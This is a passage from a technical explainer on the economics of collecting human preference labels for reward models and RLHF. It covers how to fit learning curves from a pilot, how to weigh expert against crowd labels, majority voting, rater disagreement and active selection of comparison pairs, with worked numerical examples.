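A plain logarithm fits almost as well as the square root of the logarithm. For the smallest of the three reward models, it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the other curve, too close to tell apart. When a third of the labels contradicted the true ranking, the plain logarithm fitted that model marginally better. For the two larger models, trained on noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm predicted the results significantly better. A curve that rises with the square root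 of the number of comparisons fits far worse, explaining only 80% of the variation for the smallest model. Cheaper labels would raise spending on a project if that curve were right, but under either logarithmic curve spending stays level or falls slightly. Aouad and colleagues used simulated labels, and say human preferences remain to be tested.

In studies with more than a million real votes, adding votes improved some results but not others. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a model that predicts which of 130 chatbots people will prefer for a given prompt. Its predictions were still improving at 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using users' votes as labels. The models got steadily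 better at spotting deliberately flawed responses. On tests with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved, and on tests of subjective preference the researchers found no trend.

The two results are compatible because the Chatbot Arena model predicted votes from the same website that supplied its training data, while the forum votes came from different people with different tastes. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models learned to ignore style, such as length, while some of the subjective tests reward it. More labels help only if the labelers' judgments resemble those the developer cares about.

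Forum votes can still reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy. Wang and colleagues trained their models on forum data, then on sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons. Training on forum data first helped most when human comparisons were scarce, improving results by more than 10% on some tests. This would correspond to a lower value of *a* in the win-rate formula.

Gains from more training data sometimes stop very early. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model that works from written criteria improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. The researchers credit the criteria, which leave the judge less to learn. Poor data can also stop the gains or even lower performance. At Skywork, Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing from 12 million uncurated pairs. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human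 Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

### Fitting a curve from a pilot

With such varied results, a developer can't safely borrow another project's curve. It can estimate its own from a pilot purchase:

1. Buy a random sample of labels, for example 8,000.
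2. Train one model on 2,000 of them, another on 4,000 that include the first 2,000, and another on all 8,000. If the budget allows, repeat each with different random seeds.
3. Measure every model's win rate on the same prompts, keeping those prompts out of training.
4. Fit the curve and calculate n*.

For the win-rate formula, the last step only requires fitting a straight line. The logarithm of 2 × (1 − w) falls by b for each unit increase in the logarithm of n, and the line reaches zero at n = a. If the three models win 56.5%, 62.1% and 67.0% of the time, the line gives values of about 1,000 for a and 0.2 for b, as in the example.

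The first problem is that the measured win rates are noisy. If each is based on 1,000 judgments, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The table shows what happens when the final win rate is off by that much in either direction.

| Win rate measured at 8,000 labels | Estimated b | Best number of labels | Labels needed for an 80% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.5% | 0.17 | 23,900 | 200,000 |
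| 67.0% | 0.20 | 26,000 | 99,000 |
| 68.5% | 0.23 | 27,700 | 58,000 |

The best number of labels hardly changes between the highest reading of the curve and the lowest, but the number needed to reach a fixed target more than triples. A developer budgeting for a target has to find where a nearly flat curve reaches it, so a small error in the curve's height greatly changes the number of labels needed. The stopping rule uses only the curve's slope near the pilot's range. In this example, misjudging V matters more than misreading the curve, since halving V lowers the best number to 14,600.

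Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same sensitivity in image recognition. They fitted four types of curve to results from up to 600,000 labelled images and used them to predict how many images would bring accuracy to 67%. The correct answer was 900,000. The curves predicted the accuracy at that number to within 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

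More judgments reduce the noise, but they can cost more than the answer is worth. A company needs about 19,600 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one model beats another 51% to 49%. At $2 each they cost $39,200, while the percentage point in question is worth $10,000. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found that most comparisons in large collections of human judgments involve small margins of this kind, which need far more judgments than researchers typically collect, so a pilot that finds no improvement may have been too small to detect one.

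Extrapolation is risky even with accurate measurements, because several curves can fit the same pilot. A plain logarithm and the square root of a logarithm both come within half a percentage point of the three win rates above. The best number of labels is 37,900 under the first curve and 33,800 under the second, compared with 26,000 under the win-rate formula. If the formula is right, buying 37,900 labels wastes only about $4,900. The curves' predictions differ much more for distant targets.

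Some learning curves don't rise smoothly. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, found that about 14% of the curves in a large database either got significantly worse at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The database covers classification of tabular data, so the percentage may not carry over to reward models. But *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a dip with preference data too. A small model trained to predict human choices reached 60.4%, 63.1% and 64.8% accuracy with 10%, 20% and 30% of a dataset. Its accuracy rose to 65.6% with 40% of the data, then fell to 64.9% with half, where a logarithmic curve fitted to the first three points predicts 66.8%. The drop could be noise, but a buyer who relied on the curve when going from 30% to 50% of the data would have expected a gain of 2 points and got 0.1.

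Lucas and colleagues recommend buying in as many as five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also found that each type of curve nearly always erred in one direction, so a developer can use an optimistic type and a pessimistic type as rough bounds. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) chooses the size of each round by weighing the uncertainty of the estimate against the cost of collecting more data.

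However, at the invented delay cost of $20,000 a week, pausing for a week between rounds to refit the curve would lose more money than buying half or twice the best number of labels. Extra rounds make more sense when V is much larger, or when the target is fixed, because the estimate can then be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The pilot should use human judgments even though the reward model's own scores would be cheaper, because training pushes those scores up whether or not the responses improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an experiment in which people judged summaries from a series of language models, each trained further than the last against the same reward model. Quality rose at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

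Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and found a formula for it. Let d measure how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward is:

R = d × (α − β × d)

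The constant α represents the early gains, and β represents the damage from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Reinforcement learning follows a similar formula with a logarithm in the second term. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, though the effect of data was less regular. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train directly on comparisons, so skipping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

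Overoptimization can also distort a learning curve even when the measurements are sound. More labels make the reward model more accurate, so the developer can safely train against it for longer. According to Aouad and colleagues, the limit on the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so tripling the labels raises it by about 1.1. If the developer uses a cautious limit suited to 2,000 labels for every model in the pilot, the larger datasets will look less useful than they are. If it uses a limit suited to 8,000, the model with 2,000 labels will overoptimize, and the curve will look too steep.

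The remedy is to find the best setting separately for each number of labels. Aouad and colleagues could do this easily because they could look up the true reward. A company has to use human judgments instead, so testing four settings at each of three dataset sizes requires measuring twelve win rates. If each win rate takes 1,000 judgments at $2 a judgment, the total is $24,000, more than the $16,000 the company paid for the pilot labels.

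## Expert labels, cheap labels and repeated labels

The stopping rule assumes that all labels are alike, but $7.50 can buy either about five minutes of a mathematician's time or 11 crowd comparisons at $0.67 each. Those 11 comparisons can cover different pairs of responses or all judge the same pair. The best choice depends mainly on how accurate the crowd raters are and whether they make the same mistakes.

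### A few expert labels or many cheap ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this trade-off on standard language tasks converted into yes-or-no questions. A small language model that was often wrong supplied the cheap labels, and the datasets' own answers served as expert labels. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the expert ones. They set notional prices of $1 per expert label and $0.10 per cheap label, so $64 would buy 64 expert labels or 640 cheap ones. The table shows the best purchase, averaged over five tasks.

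| Budget | Best purchase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only cheap labels | Even 640 cheap labels are too few to finish training |
| $256 to $512 | A mix | The model has learned most of what cheap labels can teach it, but there is too little money to rely on expert labels alone |
| $1,024 or more | Only expert labels | The developer can afford enough of them to finish training |

The last boundary is blurred. For three of the tasks, the best purchase at $1,025 still included cheap labels, which made up 30% of the labels but only about 4% of the spending. At $257, they made up 90% of the labels and a little under half of the spending.

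The tenfold price gap is realistic, since it is close to the gap between the mathematician's $7.50 and the crowd's $0.67. If the results carried over to human raters at those prices, a developer with a budget of about $7,700 or more should buy only expert labels.

Larger models seem to need fewer expert labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten. Mallen and Belrose consider the evidence on scale weak, and GPT-4o-mini's result may partly reflect OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The tasks in their study also drew on knowledge that the models mostly had already. A company's new policy on medical advice would not be in a model's training data, so teaching the model that policy may take more labels.

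In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between human and AI-generated preference data. Human comparisons cost an estimated $1.30 each, while those in which AI models wrote the conversations and picked the better response cost one or two cents each. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and used an AI judge to measure win rates.

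On helpfulness, the AI data produced most of its gain within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The best human data did little at $1,000, which buys 769 comparisons, but at $13,000 it overtook the AI data for two of the three models. On summarization, the human data never caught up. For one model, the win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human comparisons, and took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. Those 230 comparisons cost about $300, so a developer who judged human labels by a pilot of that size would have rejected them.

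Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing human and AI data at $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. Almost every mix did worse than the better kind alone. With Llama-3.1 8B on summarization, the mixes won 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for AI data. Mixed purchases did work for Mallen and Belrose, except at their largest budgets. They trained on the better labels last, while Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds in a single run, so a mix with the expert labels last is still worth testing at a mid-sized budget.

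Human labels also varied widely in quality. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit votes, and all three models trained on it did worse than before training, even after the researchers filtered the data. Models trained on judgments from annotators with explicit guidelines improved steadily as the budget grew.

### What a majority vote adds

Asking several people about the same item is a way to get a better label from cheap raters. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

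0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With five raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with seven, 87.4%. If each rater has accuracy p, going from one rater to three adds p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1) to the accuracy of the majority. The gain is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when p is about 79%, and it is zero when raters guess at random or are never wrong.

*Minority Reports* (2025) gives bounds on how fast the remaining errors disappear as raters are added. When many people vote, each extra rater multiplies the majority's error rate by roughly √(4p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater is right. This factor is 0.92 for raters who are right 70% of the time and 0.60 for raters who are right 90% of the time, so voting removes errors more slowly when raters are less accurate, even though their labels need it more.

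As in the switching example, asking raters in sequence saves money. The developer can ask two people and pay for a third only when they disagree, which happens 42% of the time with raters who are each 70% accurate. This gives the same 78.4% accuracy with an average of 2.42 labels per item instead of 3.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than one good rater. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three raters of unequal accuracy. If the raters are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would get better labels from the best rater alone, at a third of the cost.

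Enough cheap votes can replace an expert only if the raters' mistakes are independent. In that case, a majority vote of nine raters who are each 70% accurate would reach 90% accuracy. The nine votes would cost $6.03 at the crowd price, less than the mathematician's $7.50.

### Shared errors

Raters often make the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions or fall for the same confident but wrong answer. Suppose that on a fraction c of items, all the raters respond to the same feature and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other items they judge independently. If M is the accuracy of an independent majority, the actual accuracy is:

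c × 70% + (1 − c) × M

| Items with a shared answer | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 75.9% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 91% |
| 50% | 70% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 85% |

If raters share their answers on half the items, no number of them can match a 90% expert.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are accurate. In the bottom row, any two raters agree on 79% of items. Two independent raters who are each right 88% of the time would also agree on 79%. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs some items with expert-checked answers.

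*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar limit for a different problem, estimating from recorded data how well an untried decision rule would have worked. As annotations accumulate, the error approaches a floor set by their bias. Under some conditions, a moderate number of annotations gives a better estimate than a very large number.

In an extreme case of repeated labeling, Banerjee and colleagues had one model judge each helpfulness pair 32 times, with the order of the responses randomized. On average, 92% of the votes matched the final majority. The judging cost $1,053 of the $1,068 they spent on the dataset, so with one vote per pair the same money would have bought about 22 times as many pairs. Repeated votes reduce a model's random variation and its bias towards one position, but they can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

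### New items or more labels on old ones

Even when errors are independent, the developer could label new items instead of relabelling old ones. Sheng and colleagues compared the two on 12 standard datasets, flipping correct labels at random to imitate unreliable raters and training decision trees on the results. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and raters who were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same examples helped more than adding new ones. With 50 examples and raters who were right 80% of the time, new examples helped more, because the existing labels soon became accurate and further improvement required more varied examples.

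The cost of preparing an item often determines whether it is better to buy more labels per item or to label more items. In another of their experiments, preparing an item cost three times as much as labelling it. An item with five labels therefore cost as much as eight labels, and an item with one label cost as much as four, so the same budget covered half as many items at five labels each. With raters who were right 60% of the time, five labels per item still beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

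A rough calculation can compare labelling new items with relabelling the same ones. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, labels with accuracy q average 2q − 1. The number of labels needed to distinguish that average from noise is roughly proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², so the value of a label can be measured as (2q − 1)². A 70% accurate label then has a value of 0.16, and the majority vote of three such labels has a value of 0.32. Tripling the labels on an item therefore only doubles its value, and three new items with one label each provide 50% more value than one item with three. Repeated labelling becomes the better use of money once preparing an item costs about as much as one judgment.

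Preparation costs almost nothing when a model answers prompts that users have already written, but it is expensive when a specialist has to write the prompt. Overheads can have the same effect as expensive preparation. In the earlier example of 10,000 crowd comparisons, training and management came to $0.84 per pair, and each judgment cost $0.74 including test questions. If those overheads had stayed the same with fewer judgments, one judgment per pair would have been about as good value as three.

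The developer can also relabel only some items. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing the items with the most evenly divided votes worked badly. The same few disputed items kept getting new labels, while items on which the raters agreed but were wrong were never revisited. When three raters who are each right 60% of the time all agree, they are still wrong 23% of the time.

A better rule uses both the number of votes and the split to estimate the chance that the majority is wrong. It therefore treats a vote of 600 to 400 as settled, but not a vote of two to one. With raters who were right 60% of the time, models trained on these labels averaged 76.4% accuracy, versus 73.7% when every item got the same number of labels. The average rose to 79.5% when the rule also used the trained model's uncertainty about each item.

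Repeated labels are harder to justify when the purpose is to estimate a model's average quality. With N items and K ratings of each, the uncertainty of the average is:

variance = (variance between items + variance between raters / K) / N

If items are free and the total number of ratings is fixed, one rating per item always gives the lowest variance. If items cost money, the best number of ratings per item is:

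K = √((variance between raters × cost of an item) / (variance between items × cost of a rating))

For example, if the variance between raters is 1.5 times the variance between items, and preparing an item costs as much as six ratings, the best number of ratings per item is three.

Two studies with real ratings support spreading the budget over more items instead of rating fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found, on datasets of emotion labels, that spreading ratings over many items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budget settings, 14 of them significantly. A second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first additional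 one.

### When raters disagree about values

Many comparisons have no right answer for raters to miss, unlike the items discussed so far. If 60% of users prefer a blunt response and 40% a gentle one, the minority hasn't made a mistake.

A majority vote hides this split and also distorts the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, individual votes that divide 60 to 40 give the blunt answer a lead of 0.41 points. If the developer asks five people about each such pair and keeps only the majority's choice, the blunt answer wins 68% of the time and its lead grows to 0.77 points. With 101 people, it wins 98% of the time and leads by about 3.9 points. The extra labels make the reward model less accurate, because it scores a modest preference as if it were near-unanimous. The developer can avoid this by training on every individual vote.

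The number of raters needed per item depends on what the developer wants to measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of two models. One reproduced the answers of a pool of human raters, and the other did the same with 30% of its answers scrambled. On social media comments rated for toxicity, detecting the difference between the models' majority answers took 2,500 ratings, with one rater per comment. Comparing the full spread of opinion took 1,000 ratings, with 20 raters per comment. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, even the test of majority answers worked best with 40 raters per conversation.

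The toxicity comments were rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When the simulation instead drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings seemed to be enough rather than 2,500. A developer who treats 20 ratings from one person as if they came from 20 people can badly underestimate how many ratings a test needs.

Measuring disagreement need not be expensive. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure on every dataset tested, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Using a dataset with 100 judgments per item, Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* found that about ten annotators were enough to train a model to predict how opinion divides, but teaching it to recognise which items are disputed took 20 to 50.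 *Who and What?* (2026) suggests analysing existing datasets to find the kinds of items that divide particular groups, so that a project with little money can save its extra ratings for those items.

Vote counts alone can't separate errors from differences in values, since a 60 to 40 split could come from raters with different values or from raters who are each right 60% of the time. One test is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. Someone who made a mistake will often change their answer, while someone with different values will usually repeat it. Another test is to check whether the same raters take the same side on similar items, which requires recording who gave each label.

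Some reward models estimate each rater's reliability, so a comparison's usefulness depends on who judges it, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of RLHF. But if such a model assumes a single scale of quality for everyone, a careful rater with minority views will look unreliable, and the developer will send that person less work.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and direct answers

The developer also has to choose what to ask people for. Besides comparisons, people can provide demonstrations (good responses they write themselves) or direct answers (the correct value, such as a score or a diagnosis).

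In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained more than 1,000 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to use more comparisons than demonstrations, often about three to one. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

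Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word, and training on comparisons penalized it for moving far from its original behavior. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before the comparisons taught the model to work step by step and improved results on mathematics by 15% to 20%. A developer whose model already writes in the right format may not need this step.

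These results are based on the number of examples, but a demonstration usually costs more than a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration, compared with the Google figure of $0.67 for a comparison. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial demonstrations, comparisons remained the better purchase unless they cost much more than demonstrations.

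Direct answers matter most when the developer wants to measure something. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case in which two AI models each guess the answer for every item. A person can either supply the true answer or say more cheaply which guess is closer. The developer should buy at least some comparisons if:

price of a direct answer / price of a comparison > information from a direct answer / information from a comparison

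For both direct answers and comparisons, information means what the label adds to the AI guesses. If a direct answer costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only four times as much information, the purchase should include comparisons.

Comparisons can't entirely replace direct answers. If two models both rate a rude message as polite, a person can say which model is less wrong, but that doesn't show how rude the message is. Dong and colleagues prove that when direct answers carry information that comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of direct answers approaches zero.

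They tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". The mix of labels it chose gave more precise estimates than buying only direct answers, at price ratios from 20 to 200. However, they derived the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons lacked the mistakes real raters would have made. Their results also concern estimation, such as measuring how often a model gives unsafe advice, and don't show which labels train a model best.

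### A procedure for choosing

1. Have several cheap raters and an expert judge the same 200 or so items, and record who gave each answer. With 200 items, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.
2. Find the items that most cheap raters got wrong. If they repeatedly make the same mistake, buy expert labels for items of that kind, because more votes won't correct it.
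3. If the same raters keep taking the same side, treat the disagreement as one about values. Keep every vote, collect at least ten on disputed items and decide whose preferences the model should follow.
4. If the mistakes look independent, buy one label for each of many items. Where preparing an item costs more than a judgment, ask two people and add a third when they disagree.
5. For a new task with fewer than 1,000 examples, start with demonstrations. Put most of any further training budget into comparisons, and buy direct answers to measure how often the model is right.
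6. Before a large purchase, spend equal amounts on the two most promising options, train a model on each and have people compare the results. Make these trials large enough that a temporary drop, like the one with 230 human comparisons, doesn't decide the outcome.

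## Choosing which comparisons people should judge

Generating responses costs much less than having people judge them. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens written, sixteen responses of 300 tokens each cost about 5 cents in total. They form 120 possible pairs, and at $2 a label, a developer may be able to afford a label for only one. Active selection means choosing the pair whose label should be most useful. Picking a pair at random instead adds no cost and often works about as well.

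### What each rule looks for

Most selection rules score every candidate pair with one or more reward models and send the highest-scoring pair to a person. Suppose a developer has trained four reward models on the same labels. The table shows the probability each model assigns to a person preferring response A in five pairs, invented so that different rules select different pairs. The last column measures how much earlier labels have revealed about the feature on which the responses differ.

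| Pair | Main difference between the responses | Chance that A wins, by reward model | Information so far (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | – |
| 2 | Tone | 80%, 80%, 30%, 30% | 5 |
| 3 | B may contain a factual error | 99%, 99%, 99%, 55% | 4 |
| 4 | Only A cites its sources | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 1 |
| 5 | B is gibberish | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 10 |

The oldest rule, entropy sampling, picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. In this example, it picks pair 1, whose label would give the reward models no new information. The rule also keeps selecting questions on which people are evenly divided.

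Disagreement across the ensemble avoids this problem. If p is one reward model's prediction and p̄ is the average, then:

disagreement = average of (p − p̄)²

In pair 2 the average is 55% and every prediction is 25 points away from it, so the disagreement is 0.25² = 0.063. Pair 3 scores 0.036 and the others score zero, so the rule picks pair 2. Once all the reward models have learned that people split evenly on a pair, their disagreement disappears and the rule picks a different one.

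Specialists also call expected information gain BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Under the formula given earlier, the two leading pairs score:

- Pair 2: 0.993 − 0.802 = 0.191 bits
- Pair 3: 0.529 − 0.309 = 0.221 bits

This rule picks pair 3 because a surprising answer there would be very informative. There is a 12% chance that the person prefers B, which would raise the probability that the fourth reward model is correct from 25% to 94%.

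A third approach comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, which multiplies a list of features, φ, by a list of weights and adds up the results. The Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines those weights:

information = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × (φA − φB)(φA − φB)ᵀ

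A pair contributes a lot of information if its responses have very different features and the outcome is uncertain. The uncertainty enters through the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one response has a 99% chance of winning. Summing the contributions of the chosen pairs gives a matrix, and D-optimal design picks the pairs that most increase its determinant, a single number that grows as the joint uncertainty about all the weights shrinks.

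The calculation is simple if the responses in each of pairs 2 to 5 differ by one unit on a single feature. One more label then multiplies the determinant by:

1 + p(1 − p) / m

Using the average prediction for p, a label on pair 4 raises the determinant by 24%, compared with 5% for pair 2 and 3% for pair 3. D-optimal design therefore selects pair 4, which scored zero on both disagreement and information gain. The four reward models agree on 60% for pair 4 only because they were trained on the same labels, few of which tested whether people like cited sources. Comparing an ensemble's predictions can therefore miss gaps in the labels that all its members share. Asghari and colleagues guard against this by giving each member a small random network that training never changes, so that the members continue to differ where labels are scarce.

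Other rules select the pair with the largest predicted gap between its two responses, which is pair 5. Such pairs can be useful when a developer trains a language model directly on comparisons, because they provide a clear contrast, even though paying someone to confirm that gibberish is worse seems wasteful.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Score | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 | 1.00 bits | Pair 2, 0.99 |
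| Disagreement | 2 | 0.063 | Pair 3, 0.036 |
| Information gain | 3 | 0.22 bits | Pair 2, 0.19 |
| D-optimal design | 4 | 24% | Pair 2, 5% |
| Largest average score gap | 5 | 4.6 points | Pair 3, 3.5 |

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. They propose another score:

remaining uncertainty = width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated score gap

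If the width is two standard deviations across the ensemble, pair 2 scores 2.23 − 0.27 = 1.96 and pair 3 scores 3.81 − 3.50 = 0.31. In pair 3, the size of B's loss varies widely across the reward models, but almost all of them rate B lower.

The savings can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with many independent comparisons, all easy except one that is nearly tied. With 100 comparisons and a score gap of 0.1 on the hard one, a rule that always picks the comparison with the widest uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels. Their rule needs about 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. However, their goal is to predict the winner of every pair, and they do not show how much this improves the language model a developer then trains.

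### Filling a batch

In a batch of 20 labels, the highest-scoring pairs may all test the same preference about tone. D-optimal design automatically accounts for this overlap by giving less value to each additional label of the same kind. One label on citing sources raises m from 1 to 1.24, so the next would raise m by 19% instead of 24%. If the predictions stayed the same, the rule would choose 17 such labels before a label on tone became the better choice.

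*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the language model itself. It calculates the direction in which each candidate pair would change the model's weights, and favours pairs whose directions earlier choices haven't covered. To make this practical, it compresses each direction to a shorter list of numbers, for example 8,192. It also scales all the directions to the same length, because the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

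These rules treat all uncertainty as equally important, which is the weakness of information gain described earlier. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, weight uncertainty by its effect on the final model. They choose pairs to minimise:

trace(I × Σ⁻¹)

Here Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each weight, and I measures how much an error in each weight would change the trained model's behaviour. A weight that barely affects behaviour therefore gets few labels. The ideal calculation requires the best possible model, which nobody has yet, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead and prove that this works well if the two are close. In simulations with 12 features, the final model's shortfall from the best possible one was 4% to 44% smaller than with a D-optimal method, and 58% to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO choosing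 all its pairs in one batch.

### Disagreement in the first RLHF experiments

Christiano and colleagues were already using disagreement to choose comparisons in 2017. They generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, had three reward models predict the winners, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They then repeated the experiments with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random.

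Collecting labels throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the trained agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. A study that changes both when labels arrive and which pairs they cover must therefore separate the two effects.

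### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues report the largest measured saving. Their full system reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as conventional training did with 200,000, using a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. They compared four versions:

1. Offline: the starting model writes all the responses, and the developers train the reward model and then the language model once.
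2. Periodic: they retrain both models after every 25,600 labels, and the improved language model writes the next responses.
3. Online: they update both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, and the simulated rater compares two of them chosen at random.
4. Information-directed: the same as online training, except that the rater compares the two responses with the most disagreement across a 100-member ensemble.

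The tenfold saving comes from comparing the information-directed version with the offline one, so it includes the benefit of frequent updates. The gain from selection alone is the difference between the information-directed and online versions. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each bring enormous gains and plot a curve for each version, but they give the tenfold figure only for the complete system. A developer that already updates its models continuously should expect a smaller saving from adding selection.

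Some of the online gain also depends on a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues added to the training signal for every response. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, and adding the constant prevented this.

In one of their examples of the rule, the model was asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and it wrote several short answers. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". A rater choosing between them could express only a preference about wording. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice shows which answer is right.

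The paper's better-known figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win-rate formula from the section on learning curves to their results, and the curves imply that their system with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. One billion is 5,000 times as many labels as they had for training. To use invented numbers, suppose the fitted value of b for offline training is 0.10 and the true value is 0.12. Starting from the result at 200,000 labels, offline training would then need about 240 million labels instead of 1 billion, and the saving would be 240-fold. The tenfold result doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

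### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection, using online training for both. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, using fresh responses from the model in training. Their active selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the model's own probabilities.

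Active selection did not consistently beat random choice. Across the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random choice was ahead in all six combinations where models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels. In one of those, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for harmlessness won 85% of the time with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

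Active selection did prevent some collapses, in which a model scores well with the judge but loses its general abilities. Oh and colleagues found these collapses by also testing the trained models on seven standard benchmarks. In one example, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points in seven of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. In most of these cases, the three training runs differed so widely that a single collapsed run probably accounts for the fall. In one of the three active-selection cases, the model trained with random choice did not collapse.

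Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, and it is when labels are nearly free. It matters less with paid raters. At a hypothetical GPU price of $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost 19 cents, adding less than 10% to the price of a $2 judgment even if each cycle produced only one label. The stronger objection to the method they tested is that it didn't improve the results.

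### When large gaps work best

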